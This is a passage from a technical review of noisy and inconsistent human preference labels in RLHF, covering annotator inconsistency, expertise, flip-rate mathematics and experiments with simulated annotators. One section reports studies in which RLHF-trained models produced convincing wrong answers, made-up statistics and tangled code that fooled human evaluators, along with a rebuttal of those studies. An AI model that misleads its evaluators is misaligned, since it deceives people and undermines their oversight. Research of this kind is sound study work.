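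The paper's best-known numbers come from a third analysis, which measures inconsistency without any repeats. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept only the theme labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's scores within the theme ÷ average variance of equally large random sets of that annotator's scores.

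A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's scores for prompts on one topic, such as privacy, varied about as much as their scores for unrelated prompts. Most annotators had ratios below 1. Annotators with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than those with ratios above it, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65.

The researchers then simulated small votes by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt, with a score of 50 as the line between harmful and harmless. According to the abstract, removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. An appendix lists 17 changed verdicts when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% could be the 17 changes out of about 91 prompts, or all 28 changes out of about 150. If it combines both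 counts, removing the inconsistent half changed about 11% of verdicts. Removing half the annotators at random would also change some verdicts near the line, so even the lower figure isn't all due to inconsistency.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive, but the ratio doesn't measure whether anyone contradicted themselves. Suppose five prompts about drugs range from a question about safe doses to a request for a recipe. An annotator who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 has drawn sensible distinctions, but will have a higher ratio within that theme than one who draws none and scores all five at 90. Annotators who think nearly everything in a theme is very harmful also have little room to vary their scores, which could by itself produce the link between consistency and severity.

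Developers probably can't screen for a high ratio in advance. In the analysis, annotators' age, sex, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, and the ratios didn't divide people into a good group and a bad one.

### Asking again after three days

These results all concern scores, but most reward models learn from comparisons. Someone in a generous mood might score every answer 20 points higher without changing which one they prefer, so the PRISM and PluriHarms rates can't be converted into flip rates. A better way to measure flip rates is to show people the same comparison again.

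The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes from such a test. Ten participants compared the same pairs of answers again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons. The questions came from the participants' own ChatGPT histories, and the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially. The changes are therefore hard to explain by ignorance of what the user wanted or by near-identical answers.

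If each person had a fixed latent preference and erred independently each time, setting the earlier formula for two annotators, 2ε(1 − ε), equal to the 32% of choices that changed would give a flip rate ε of 20%. This estimate is probably too high, because the scale included "about the same" and switching to that option counted as a changed choice.

Participants repeated 34 of their 46 "much better" choices (73.9%) and 17 of their 29 "slightly better" choices (58.6%). The Bradley–Terry model would predict this difference if "much better" marks a larger score gap. However, with so few comparisons, the difference of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about 22 points. The researchers tested their reward model on only the "much better" pairs, which makes the test cleaner but leaves out the cases where people are least sure.

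Another recent experiment found much steadier judgments. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight annotators to rate how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. Each annotator saw three pairs a second time, with the answers in the opposite order. This gave 24 repeated ratings each for overall similarity, similarity of meaning and similarity of form, and no rating changed by more than one point.

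The two results conflict less than they seem to. The repeats in Qiu and colleagues' experiment came in the same round, as few as 12 items later, when annotators may have remembered their first answer. They also judged similarity, which may be easier to settle than preference. A one-point change matters more in a comparison, where it can turn "slightly better" into "about the same". Annotators repeated their exact similarity score in 67% to 79% of cases, which isn't far from the 68% in the other result.

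Qiu and colleagues also found that annotators agreed with themselves more than with one another. Two annotators' ratings were within one point of each other in 78% to 84% of cases, compared with 100% for repeated ratings by the same annotator. At least some of the disagreement between annotators was therefore stable.

Researchers who swap the order of the answers can mistake disagreement between annotators for inconsistency in one annotator. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had graduate-level annotators judge pairs of answers in both orders, but gave the two orders to different annotators. The verdicts conflicted 14.5% of the time on an easy set and 33.2% on a hard one. They take this to mean that people struggle to maintain consistent preferences, but the figures measure disagreement between annotators, plus any effect of order.

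### Would it all average out?

The standard defence of RLHF is that inconsistencies are small and disappear when developers combine enough labels. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that some inconsistencies depend on the wording or the situation, and those won't disappear. The reactor prompts support this, but random inconsistency can largely cancel out. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbots' answers, repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves and estimated people's overall preferences from each half. The halves agreed almost perfectly, with reliabilities of 0.975 when the advertisements carried a label and 0.966 when they didn't. This is good evidence that the averages contain little random error, but it can't rule out a shared bias, because wording that misleads everyone would affect both halves equally.

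Another objection is that statisticians already have models for systematic noise, with separate parameters for each annotator and item. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could fit the patterns, but say that the four kinds of response need different treatment. For example, they agree that if an annotator chooses A in 75% of situations, it is reasonable to train on this as a weak preference. That would be a mistake if the annotator chose A so often because it usually appeared first. A model can separate these cases only if someone has varied the order and recorded it, so the disagreement may be more about what data to collect than about the mathematics. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that standard noise models work badly when annotators are biased towards permissive judgments, but their evidence for that bias is the inconsistency ratio.

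Repeating questions costs money. The authors calculate that repeating 5% of items in a 10,000-item project would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. The repeated questions would reveal people who answer at random, but they wouldn't distinguish a non-attitude from a constructed preference. They would also miss an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something broader, since that person answers consistently. Changing the questions can reveal more than repeating them.

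Some critics expect human preferences to matter less as developers rely more on rewards that a program can check. Ghafouri and colleagues think this is possible, but point out that people still judge what counts as safe, helpful or acceptable. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are across RLHF datasets or how much they harm the finished models. They didn't train a reward model, so they can't say whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve one. They accept that many everyday comparisons, where one answer is clearly better, probably reflect stable preferences.

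The simplest alternative explanation is that annotators weren't paying attention. The paper argues against this because inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks, and they depend on the content. The PluriHarms figures support this. Someone who scored prompts at random would give two scores more than 30 points apart 49% of the time. The 5% rate on the Goldman Sachs pair therefore implies that at most about one annotator in ten was scoring at random, which could explain only about 5 percentage points of the 24% rate on the reactor pair. Annotators may still have skimmed the technical prompts more than the easy ones.

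### Labels the annotator never meant

Some annotators aren't trying to answer the question. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors read a user's prompt, summarize what they think the user wants, and rate and critique several answers. About a week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that some people training OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for letting AI do the work.

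Cox spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents. One contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught using AI. Another admitted using it and shared what they said was a termination letter. Mercor, which hires such contractors, confirmed that it prohibits them from using language models and removes those it catches.

These accounts show that the practice exists and that employers punish it. They don't show what share of the labels it affects, because the evidence is a few people's impressions and covers only those who got caught. Reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. The first two appear only in written critiques, so if an annotator copies a chatbot's choice between A and B, only the speed might reveal it.

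A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer to sabotage the training, and otherwise paid no attention and chose at random. This is one anonymous account, and Cox doesn't connect it to any particular dataset or model. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating answers. That is probably right if saboteurs are rare. If annotators can identify the better answer 80% of the time, and one in a hundred deliberately picks the other one, the share of correct labels falls from 80% to 79.4%. The damage would be greater if a saboteur were the only annotator for a specialized subject.

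Repeated questions would expose only some of this behaviour. Someone who picks at random contradicts themselves on about half of the repeats. A saboteur who reliably spots the better answer will reject it both times and look consistent. An annotator who pastes every question into a chatbot may look consistent too. If several annotators use the same chatbot, they will share its mistakes, and a majority vote won't remove those mistakes.

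Honest annotators can also run out of time. OSnews quotes a Bloomberg report from the early days of Google's chatbot race with OpenAI, in which six contract workers described growing workloads and increasingly complex tasks. They assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise, and documents showed deadlines as short as three minutes. The annotators in Feng and colleagues' experiment took an average of 7.3 minutes per comparison on the easy set and 10.4 on the hard one. Three minutes may be enough for a short answer, and the report doesn't measure how many judgments the deadlines made less reliable. In a survey of 160 workers and 15 interviews, the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) found that poor working conditions were widespread in American data work, but this finding isn't evidence about the accuracy of the labels.

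It is also unclear whether the Google workers' ratings were preference labels in the sense used here. In a statement quoted by Android Authority, Google said that its raters' scores "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help it measure how well its systems work. If so, rushed ratings would mainly make those measurements less accurate, and would affect training only through the decisions developers base on them.

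## When reliability depends on the annotator's skill

The Google raters who assessed medication doses without medical training may have been very good at judging whether the same answers were clear or polite. An annotator's reliability is the probability that their label on a given kind of pair matches the latent preference, so the same person can be reliable on some kinds of pairs and unreliable on others. An average error rate for a whole dataset doesn't show these differences.

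The Bradley–Terry formula can represent an annotator's skill with the rationality parameter, β. Suppose answer A is better than answer B, and three annotators would all agree on this and on the size of the score gap if they knew enough.

| Annotator | β | Chance of picking A at a gap of 1 | Chance of picking A at a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 2 | 88% | 99.8% |
| Unskilled | 0.2 | 55% | 65% |
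| Misled | −1 | 27% | 5% |

An unskilled annotator does little better than guessing, and a misled one usually picks the worse answer. Assuming a shared preference is reasonable for questions about drug doses or algorithms, but not for matters of taste such as which necklace to choose.

### Guessing and being misled

Labels from annotators who are nearly guessing are weak evidence individually, but many of them combined can be accurate. If annotators err independently, a majority vote of about 140 people with β = 0.2 is as accurate as one person with β = 2 when the gap between the options is 1. If something misleads the annotators so that each is more likely to choose the wrong answer, adding more of them makes that answer more likely to win the vote.

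A misled annotator's labels can still help a developer who knows the annotator is misled. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, tested this in a small version of Pac-Man, where simulated annotators marked individual moves as right or wrong. Once the program had learned each annotator's reliability, one who was right 20% of the time helped about as much as one who was right 80%.

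Suppose a move is equally likely to be good or bad. Approval from an annotator who is right 80% of the time makes the odds 4 to 1 that the move is good, and approval from one who is right 20% of the time makes them 4 to 1 that it is bad. Approval from someone who is right half the time leaves the odds even. But when the program assumed that an annotator was right 80% of the time and the true figure was very different, it performed much worse.

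Real people are seldom misled about everything. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives a famous example from psychology. Linda is outspoken and cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Training in a subject doesn't rule out such mistakes. Physicians can fix on an early diagnosis of asthma and discount later signs of heart failure.

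Horter and colleagues had a language model estimate how likely each label was to reflect a bias, and lowered β for the suspicious ones. Models trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often. Because their β always lies between 0 and 1, training can nearly ignore a biased label but never reverse it. The researchers simulated the labels by taking test questions with known answers and, by default, marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. The experiment therefore can't show how often these biases affect real annotators comparing chatbots' answers.

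A negative β describes misled annotators crudely, because it implies that they go wrong more often as the gap widens. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) instead gives each feature of a robot's movement its own β, with 0 meaning that the person ignored that feature. Suppose path A earns 1 point more than path B for speed but loses 2 points for spilling coffee, so B is better by 1 point overall. Someone who judges speed well but misses the spill sees A as 1 point better and picks B only 27% of the time, the same rate as an annotator with β = −1.

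### A different β for every pair

Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave what appears to be the first formal statement of this problem for RLHF, and called it the expertise problem. They made β a function of the pair as well as the annotator:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(A, B) × (r(A) − r(B))).

Each annotator has a specialty, and their reliability, β, falls off in a bell curve as the distance between the specialty and the pair being compared grows. In a simplified form, β = exp(−b²d²), where d is that distance and a larger b means a narrower specialty.

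Suppose a robot's walking speed runs from 0 to 1, and b = 3. One annotator specializes in slow walks, around 0.2, and another in fast ones, around 0.8. When the slow-walk specialist compares two walks at 0.2, β is 1, and they pick the better one 73% of the time at a gap of 1. A pair with one slow walk and one fast walk, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman call an inter-domain pair, is 0.6 away from both specialties. β falls to about 0.04, and either specialist is right only 51% of the time. Hiring more people with the same two specialties wouldn't help much with these pairs.

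The researchers tested the effect on two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. They used PEBBLE, an RLHF method designed to need relatively few labels, and four simulated annotators with different specialties supplied those labels. In the basic version, a random annotator judged each pair. In the others, the annotator with the highest β for that pair judged it. The researchers also varied how they selected pairs, choosing those on which several reward models disagreed, those with similar segments (to avoid inter-domain pairs), or those that scored well on both criteria.

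| Annotator | Pairs | Final reward, pole balancing | Final reward, walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Reward models disagree | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert | Reward models disagree | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert | Similar segments | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert | Both | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Choosing the most expert annotator more than tripled the reward for walking and nearly doubled it for balancing. Each figure is an average over five runs, and the ± shows how much the runs varied. The walking gain is far too large to be chance, but the balancing gain is less certain, at about 1.7 times its standard error. Similar segments seem to have helped slightly with walking but not with balancing, possibly because comparing two near-identical segments gives the reward model little information.

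The program picked the best annotator by looking up the true β, the same function that generated the labels. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that no real system has access to it. Their experiment shows that ignoring expertise can make results much worse, but not that a developer could recover the loss. Recovering it depends on estimating reliability from the labels themselves, which is much harder.

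### Whom to ask

Even when the true β is known, the most expert annotator isn't always the best one to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) points out that contrary labels help in estimating the size of the gap between two answers' scores. An annotator who never errs can therefore be less informative than one who sometimes picks the worse answer.

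A label's Fisher information measures how precisely we can estimate the gap from it. Here it equals β²p(1 − p), where p is the annotator's chance of picking the better answer. At a gap of 1, a label from an annotator with β = 2 provides 0.42 units of information. An annotator with β = 10 almost never errs at that gap, but each label provides only 0.005 units, about half the 0.010 from an annotator with β = 0.2, who is nearly guessing.

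Barnett and colleagues tested the idea on an invented restaurant recommendation task with 21 simulated annotators, whose β values ranged from 0 to 4. For each of 100 questions, their program chose the annotator whose answer was expected to reduce its error most. This worked better than always asking the most rational annotator or choosing one at random. The program tended to ask high-β annotators first, to learn which restaurants were better, and lower-β annotators later, to learn how much better.

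The advantage depends on people making more mistakes when the gap is small. If an annotator misreads one answer in ten regardless of the gap, we can't infer its size from how often they make mistakes. Barnett and colleagues also assumed that each annotator's β was known and constant, and they list specialization and systematic bias as topics for future work.

Experts also cost more, and someone has to decide when another label is worth paying for. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) treats asking for labels and acting on them as one problem. In the main example, a program recommends AI conferences to a student. At each step it either makes a recommendation or asks one of three simulated professors which of two kinds of paper is more relevant. The program earned more reward when it could choose the professor than when one was assigned at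 random, in which case it typically failed to find the best conference.

That is an easy test of matching people to questions, because the professors' β values were 0, 0.01 and 50. Even at a gap of 3, the middle professor is right only 50.7% of the time, so the program mostly had to avoid two professors who were guessing or nearly guessing. In principle, the middle professor can sometimes be more informative than the best one, as Freedman and colleagues suggest, for the reason Barnett and colleagues give. But telling a gap of 3 from a gap of 1 with reasonable confidence would take about 40,000 of this professor's answers, and each run lasted 1,000 steps.

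For language models, *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) gives each annotator a separate β for each subject, such as economics or music. The method chooses the pair and the annotator together to make the estimated reward as precise as possible. The mathematical guarantees assume that every β is known, though in one experiment the researchers estimated the values from past labels. A β for each subject is coarser than one for each pair but much easier to estimate, because an annotator may judge many economics questions and will rarely judge the same pair twice.

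### Are experts more accurate, or only more alike?

Most of these experiments used simulated annotators whose skill the researchers had set. The skill of real annotators is difficult to judge. Experts who agree with one another may all be right, or they may have learned the same habits, and only an answer key can show which.

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) used an answer key to score participants' judgments of whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, and other crowdworkers 69.0%. A group of local students reached 80.8%, although English was their second language and the crowdworkers' first. The groups clearly differed in skill, or perhaps care, but the crowdworkers' self-described expertise didn't predict their accuracy. The paper suggests that the recruitment site didn't make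 clear that "expertise" meant linguistics.

Most comparisons of experts with other people have no answer key. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, reanalysed scores for 101 proposed designs for an arm for Astrobee, a free-flying NASA robot. Evaluators rated each design from 1 to 7 for feasibility, novelty and overall quality. Kitch and Shah measured how much the overall scores still varied after accounting for feasibility and novelty, and called this the irreducible error. A low value means that evaluators who agreed on a design's feasibility and novelty also gave it similar overall scores.

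| Evaluators' expertise | Evaluations | Irreducible error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics and aerospace | 89 | 0.41 | 0.24–0.60 |
| One of the two | 719 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.79 |
| Neither | 3,042 | 0.85 | 0.77–0.92 |

The pattern fits the idea that expertise makes people's judgments less noisy, but it shows consistency rather than accuracy, because nobody established which designs were best. Evaluators with the same training might share a poor rule for weighing novelty against feasibility. The analysis also starts from each evaluator's own scores for feasibility and novelty, so an evaluator who wrongly thinks an impossible design is feasible can still look perfectly consistent.

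The lowest figure is also the least certain, because 89 evaluations spread over 49 possible combinations of the two scores average fewer than two per combination. The difference between evaluators with one relevant field and those with none isn't statistically significant on this measure. The evaluators gave ratings, not comparisons, so the figures don't convert into flip rates.

Even experts often disagree about language models' answers. MultiPref's experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), yet two experts judging the same pair of answers gave different labels about half the time. On the pairs where each group agreed internally, Jha found that the experts' label differed from the crowd workers' 23.6% of the time, counting cases where only one group called a tie. The two groups preferred opposite answers 9.2% of the time. Any of these differences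 could mean that the experts spotted errors the crowd missed, or that they wanted more technical answers or answers of a different length.

Jha made a similar comparison on MT-Bench between two groups with a claim to expertise, the benchmark's creators and the experts they recruited. On 246 sets of judgments where each group agreed internally, the two groups picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time, about as often as MultiPref's experts and crowd workers did. The datasets differ, so this is only suggestive, but it gives some reason to doubt that skill explains most of the gap between experts and crowds.

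The three language models Jha tested as judges agreed with MultiPref's crowd workers more than with its experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A developer who checks a simulated annotator only against crowd labels could therefore overestimate how well it matches experts. In a study of text classification, however, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agreed with trained human coders more than crowd workers did. This study, too, measured agreement without treating anyone's labels as correct.

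### Wrong answers that sound right

An annotator's reliability can also change because the answers change. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people misjudged a language model's answers before and after RLHF. Their study had answer keys, unlike the studies of agreement. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Careful readers with no time limit had determined which answer was correct, so the key approximates what the evaluators would have said with care and full information. In the programming task, a program counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests.

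Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question and the students had ten. For the reading task, they trained the model once with a reward model built for that task and once with a general one built from chatbot users' preferences.

| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted as correct, before → after |
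|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The readers were close to guessing at an error rate of 42.9%, and at 58.5% they did worse than a coin toss, so they were misled in the sense used above. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, since the readers used the full three minutes in both cases and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs. The effect was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of evaluators making more errors after RLHF, depending on the set-up.

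Errors in the later answers were harder to detect. One made-up argument cited economic statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the figures showed the answer was correct. Incorrect programs became more tangled and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the later program passed only 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one, but the evaluator recognized only the earlier one as incorrect.

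Time pressure surely contributed, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which is too long to read properly in three minutes. The results are good evidence about rushed evaluators but weaker evidence about people who can check everything.

Why the model became misleading is also seriously disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but could not check it. After they fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

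This considerably weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It has much less effect on the finding that evaluators accepted more of the wrong answers even with the passage in front of them. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the experiment or retrain the programming model, though they found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short too. They also accept that training a model to win people's approval gives it an incentive to mislead them.

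*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that the share of a model's answers receiving the top satisfaction rating rose sharply after RLHF, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements. The result shows that approval and misleading language can rise together, but it does not show how many evaluators believed something false.

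None of this shows whether experts resist persuasive errors better than other people. Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different ability, which they list as a limitation. Their programmers started with a lower error rate than their readers, but the tasks and time limits differed. After RLHF, the programmers' error rate rose by 14.4 percentage points, even though they could run the code. The larger of the two increases among the readers was only slightly greater.

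## What noisy labels do to the learned reward and the trained policy

The effect of wrong labels on the trained policy depends largely on which labels are wrong, because a reward model averages out some mistakes and learns others as if they were preferences. If annotators get 20% of pairs wrong, the policy may be almost as good as one trained on correct labels, or it may learn the opposite of what people want. Random mistakes are the easiest to analyse.

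### Random flips shrink the gaps

Suppose people would choose answer A over answer B with probability P if nobody slipped, and a slip reverses each choice with probability ε. A label for A can come from someone who chose A and didn't slip, with probability (1 − ε)P, or from someone who chose B and did, with probability ε(1 − P). Together these give

observed rate for A = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P.

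*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a method for training language models on noisy labels, uses the same formula with a separate error rate for each annotator.

With ε = 0.2, a true rate of 73% becomes 64%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model fits the 64% without correcting for the noise, so it learns a score gap of about 0.57 instead of 1. A true rate of 95% becomes 77%, and the gap falls from 2.9 to 1.2.

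| True gap | Learned gap, ε = 0.1 | Learned gap, ε = 0.2 | Learned gap, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.22 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 0.40 |

As long as ε is below one half, the better answer in each pair keeps the higher score, but large score gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones. At ε = 0.2, a gap of 0.5 keeps about 60% of its size and a gap of 5 keeps 27%. No learned gap can exceed 1.39 at this noise level, because even a perfect answer will lose one comparison in five.

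If every reward gap shrank by the same factor, a developer could compensate by weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model. But uneven shrinking can change what the policy does. Suppose a robot's usual route scores 0. A shortcut scores 1 when it works, which is 75% of the time, and −5 when the robot crashes. The shortcut averages −0.5, so the robot should avoid it. Now suppose annotators compare a successful shortcut and a crash with the usual route, and 20% of their labels are flipped. The reward model learns 0.57 for success and −1.36 for a crash, so the shortcut now averages about +0.09. A robot trained on these rewards takes the shortcut, even though the reward model ranks all three outcomes correctly.

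A similar problem can arise without any flipped labels. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) trained simulated robots to keep their average cost, a measure of unsafe behaviour, below a limit. The robots learned the cost from comparisons and from labels marking behaviour as safe or unsafe, all free of noise. With a standard Bradley–Terry cost model, the true cost reached 27.0 against a limit of 20 in a goal-reaching task, and 50.8 against a limit of 40 in a button-pressing task. Robots trained on the true cost ended at 20.7 and 38.3. The researchers attribute the overshoot to the model underestimating the enormous costs of a few runs in which accidents led to further accidents. On three simpler tasks with a speed limit, the overshoot was small or absent.

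Random flips can even reverse the order of two answers that nobody compared directly. Suppose A is 5 points better than C, and annotators compare the two. B is only 3 points better than C, and annotators compare both B and C with D, which lies halfway between them. At ε = 0.2, the gap of 5 shrinks to 1.36, while each gap of 1.5 shrinks to 0.80. B is then 1.61 above C, which puts it above A. More labels on the same three pairs wouldn't help. A real reward model also generalises from thousands of other pairs, which may reduce the effect.

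### When the order fails

When ε exceeds one half, 1 − 2ε is negative, so the learned order of a single pair reverses. At ε = 0.7, a true preference rate of 95% becomes 32% in the labels, and the reward model learns a reward gap of −0.75.

An average flip rate can hide pairs that are usually mislabeled. If ε is 0.7 on one pair in ten and 0.1 on the rest, the average is 16%, which looks harmless. But training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, so a few bad pairs can have a large effect. If labelers usually prefer a confident falsehood to a plain correct answer in those pairs, the policy will learn to write confident falsehoods, even though such pairs were rare in the training data.

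With too few labels, flips can reverse the order by chance. If annotators prefer A with probability 73% and 11 of them judge the pair, the majority picks B about 5% of the time. At ε = 0.2 this rises to 17%, and it takes about 33 labels to bring it back to 5%. For close pairs, the number of labels needed is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε)², so it is 2.8 times higher at ε = 0.2 than without flips, 25 times higher at 0.4 and 100 times higher at 0.45.

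A shortage of labels is a particular problem when a system learns each user's preferences separately. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses machines such as exoskeletons, whose users will each label only a few movements. The method first learns to represent movements from everyone's unlabelled recordings, which keeps label noise out of that step. It then groups people with similar preferences and fits one reward model per group. In simulated walking and running tasks with sparse, noisy labels, policies shared within a group served users better than a separate policy for each person.

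A large reward model can also memorise wrong labels, because it has enough parameters to fit every label separately. At the start of training, all labels have equal influence, so the correct majority sets the direction. Once the model has learned a reward gap of 3 between two answers, a label that agrees with the gap produces a gradient of only 0.05, while one that contradicts it produces a gradient of 0.95, so a single flipped label has about as much influence as 20 correct ones. If training continues long enough, the model may learn an exception for that pair, and it can carry the mistake over to similar answers.

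Developers can limit memorisation by stopping early. Aouad and colleagues passed through their data only once, so the reward model never saw the same label twice. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, had only a few thousand labels and held out about 37% of them for validation. When the error on those labels rose too far above the training error, the program strengthened a penalty on large weights. They also replaced the predicted probability P with 0.9P + 0.05. This is the flip formula with ε = 0.05, and it is a simple version of the corrected losses in the next section.

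Making a reward model treat similar behaviour alike, as a defence against noisy labels, can remove correct ones. *STRAPPER* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two nearly identical clips of a car driving straight, but in the second the car fails to avoid a pedestrian. A third clip, of crooked but careful driving, should rank below the first and above the second. A method that assumes similar pairs have the same label will treat one of these correct labels as noise. Kang and colleagues instead penalise the model when its predictions fit labels borrowed from unrelated pairs.

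### Simulating faulty annotators

To measure the damage from noisy labels, researchers need to know which labels are wrong, so most experiments use simulated annotators whose choices are based on a known reward. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, uses imperfect annotators. Earlier work had mostly simulated annotators that always chose the option with the higher true reward, which *B-Pref* calls unrealistic.

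Suppose segment A earns rewards of 4, 1 and 0 at three successive steps, and segment B earns 0, 1 and 3. The totals are 5 and 4, so A is better. The thresholds and rates below are illustrative.

| Simulated annotator | Rule | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Picks the higher total | A |
| Random | Draws from the Bradley–Terry formula, with β = 1 | A, 73% of the time |
| Short-sighted | Gives each moment half the weight of the next one | B |
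| Mistaken | Reverses the perfect label 10% of the time | A, 90% of the time |
| Skipping | Gives no label if both totals are below 6 | None |
| Indifferent | Calls a tie if the totals differ by less than 2 | Tie |

*RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy preferences, defines these annotators the same way but omits the random one. Each affects the learned reward differently. The random annotator's choices follow the formula that the reward model already assumes, so with enough labels the model can recover the true gaps. The mistaken annotator makes the learned gaps smaller than the true ones. The short-sighted annotator teaches a different reward, in which a good ending makes up for a bad start, and more labels won't correct it. The skipping annotator mostly withholds labels early in training, when the robot does everything badly. The indifferent annotator hides small differences,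 but its labels correctly show that they are small.

These annotators all share one true reward, so they cannot disagree about what the robot should do. The mistaken annotator is as likely to err on an easy pair as on one that would fool an expert. The rules also do not represent annotators who get tired, change their minds about the task, copy a chatbot's answer or fall for a persuasive error.

The benchmark also fits robots better than text. Gao and colleagues argue that readers don't usually judge a text by its last part, and that annotators of text usually can't skip a pair or call a tie. The point about ties is too general, since MultiPref and MT-Bench both allowed them. A reader with three minutes for a long passage may judge only the part they managed to read, which is a version of the short-sighted problem.

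### Adding wrong labels on purpose

Ibarz and colleagues trained programs to play nine Atari games from expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. In most runs, a simulated annotator chose the clip with the higher game score. In others, contractors compared the clips and made mistakes 5–10% of the time. The researchers added mistakes to the simulated labels to see how much such errors mattered.

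Wrong labels at a rate of 5–10% had a minor effect in most games but did serious harm in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Players rarely score in that game, so in many pairs neither clip contains any points. The few pairs with points provide most of the information, so mislabeling one of them probably does more harm. The reward model already allowed for 5% of labels being flipped, so these results may understate the harm to a model without that allowance.

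Gao and colleagues tested much higher noise rates on language models. They trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and to answer users in conversation, and used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to supply the correct preferences. The smaller model wrote eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs and labelled with a chosen amount of noise. After DPO training, they measured the win rate, which is how often the reward model scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's.

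Below 30% noise, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The flip formula helps explain the difference. Going from 10% to 20% noise reduces 1 − 2ε by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, while going from 40% to 50% reduces it from 0.2 to 0. The win rate was still above 50% at 45% noise, but it fell below 50% when the labels were random.

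According to the paper's abstract, a 10-point increase in noise can lower the win rate by 30 points, and later papers repeat this as a general warning. Cao and colleagues, for example, cite the drop without mentioning that it occurred only when the labels were already close to random. Judging by the same experiment, the drop would be much smaller for a dataset with 15% noise.

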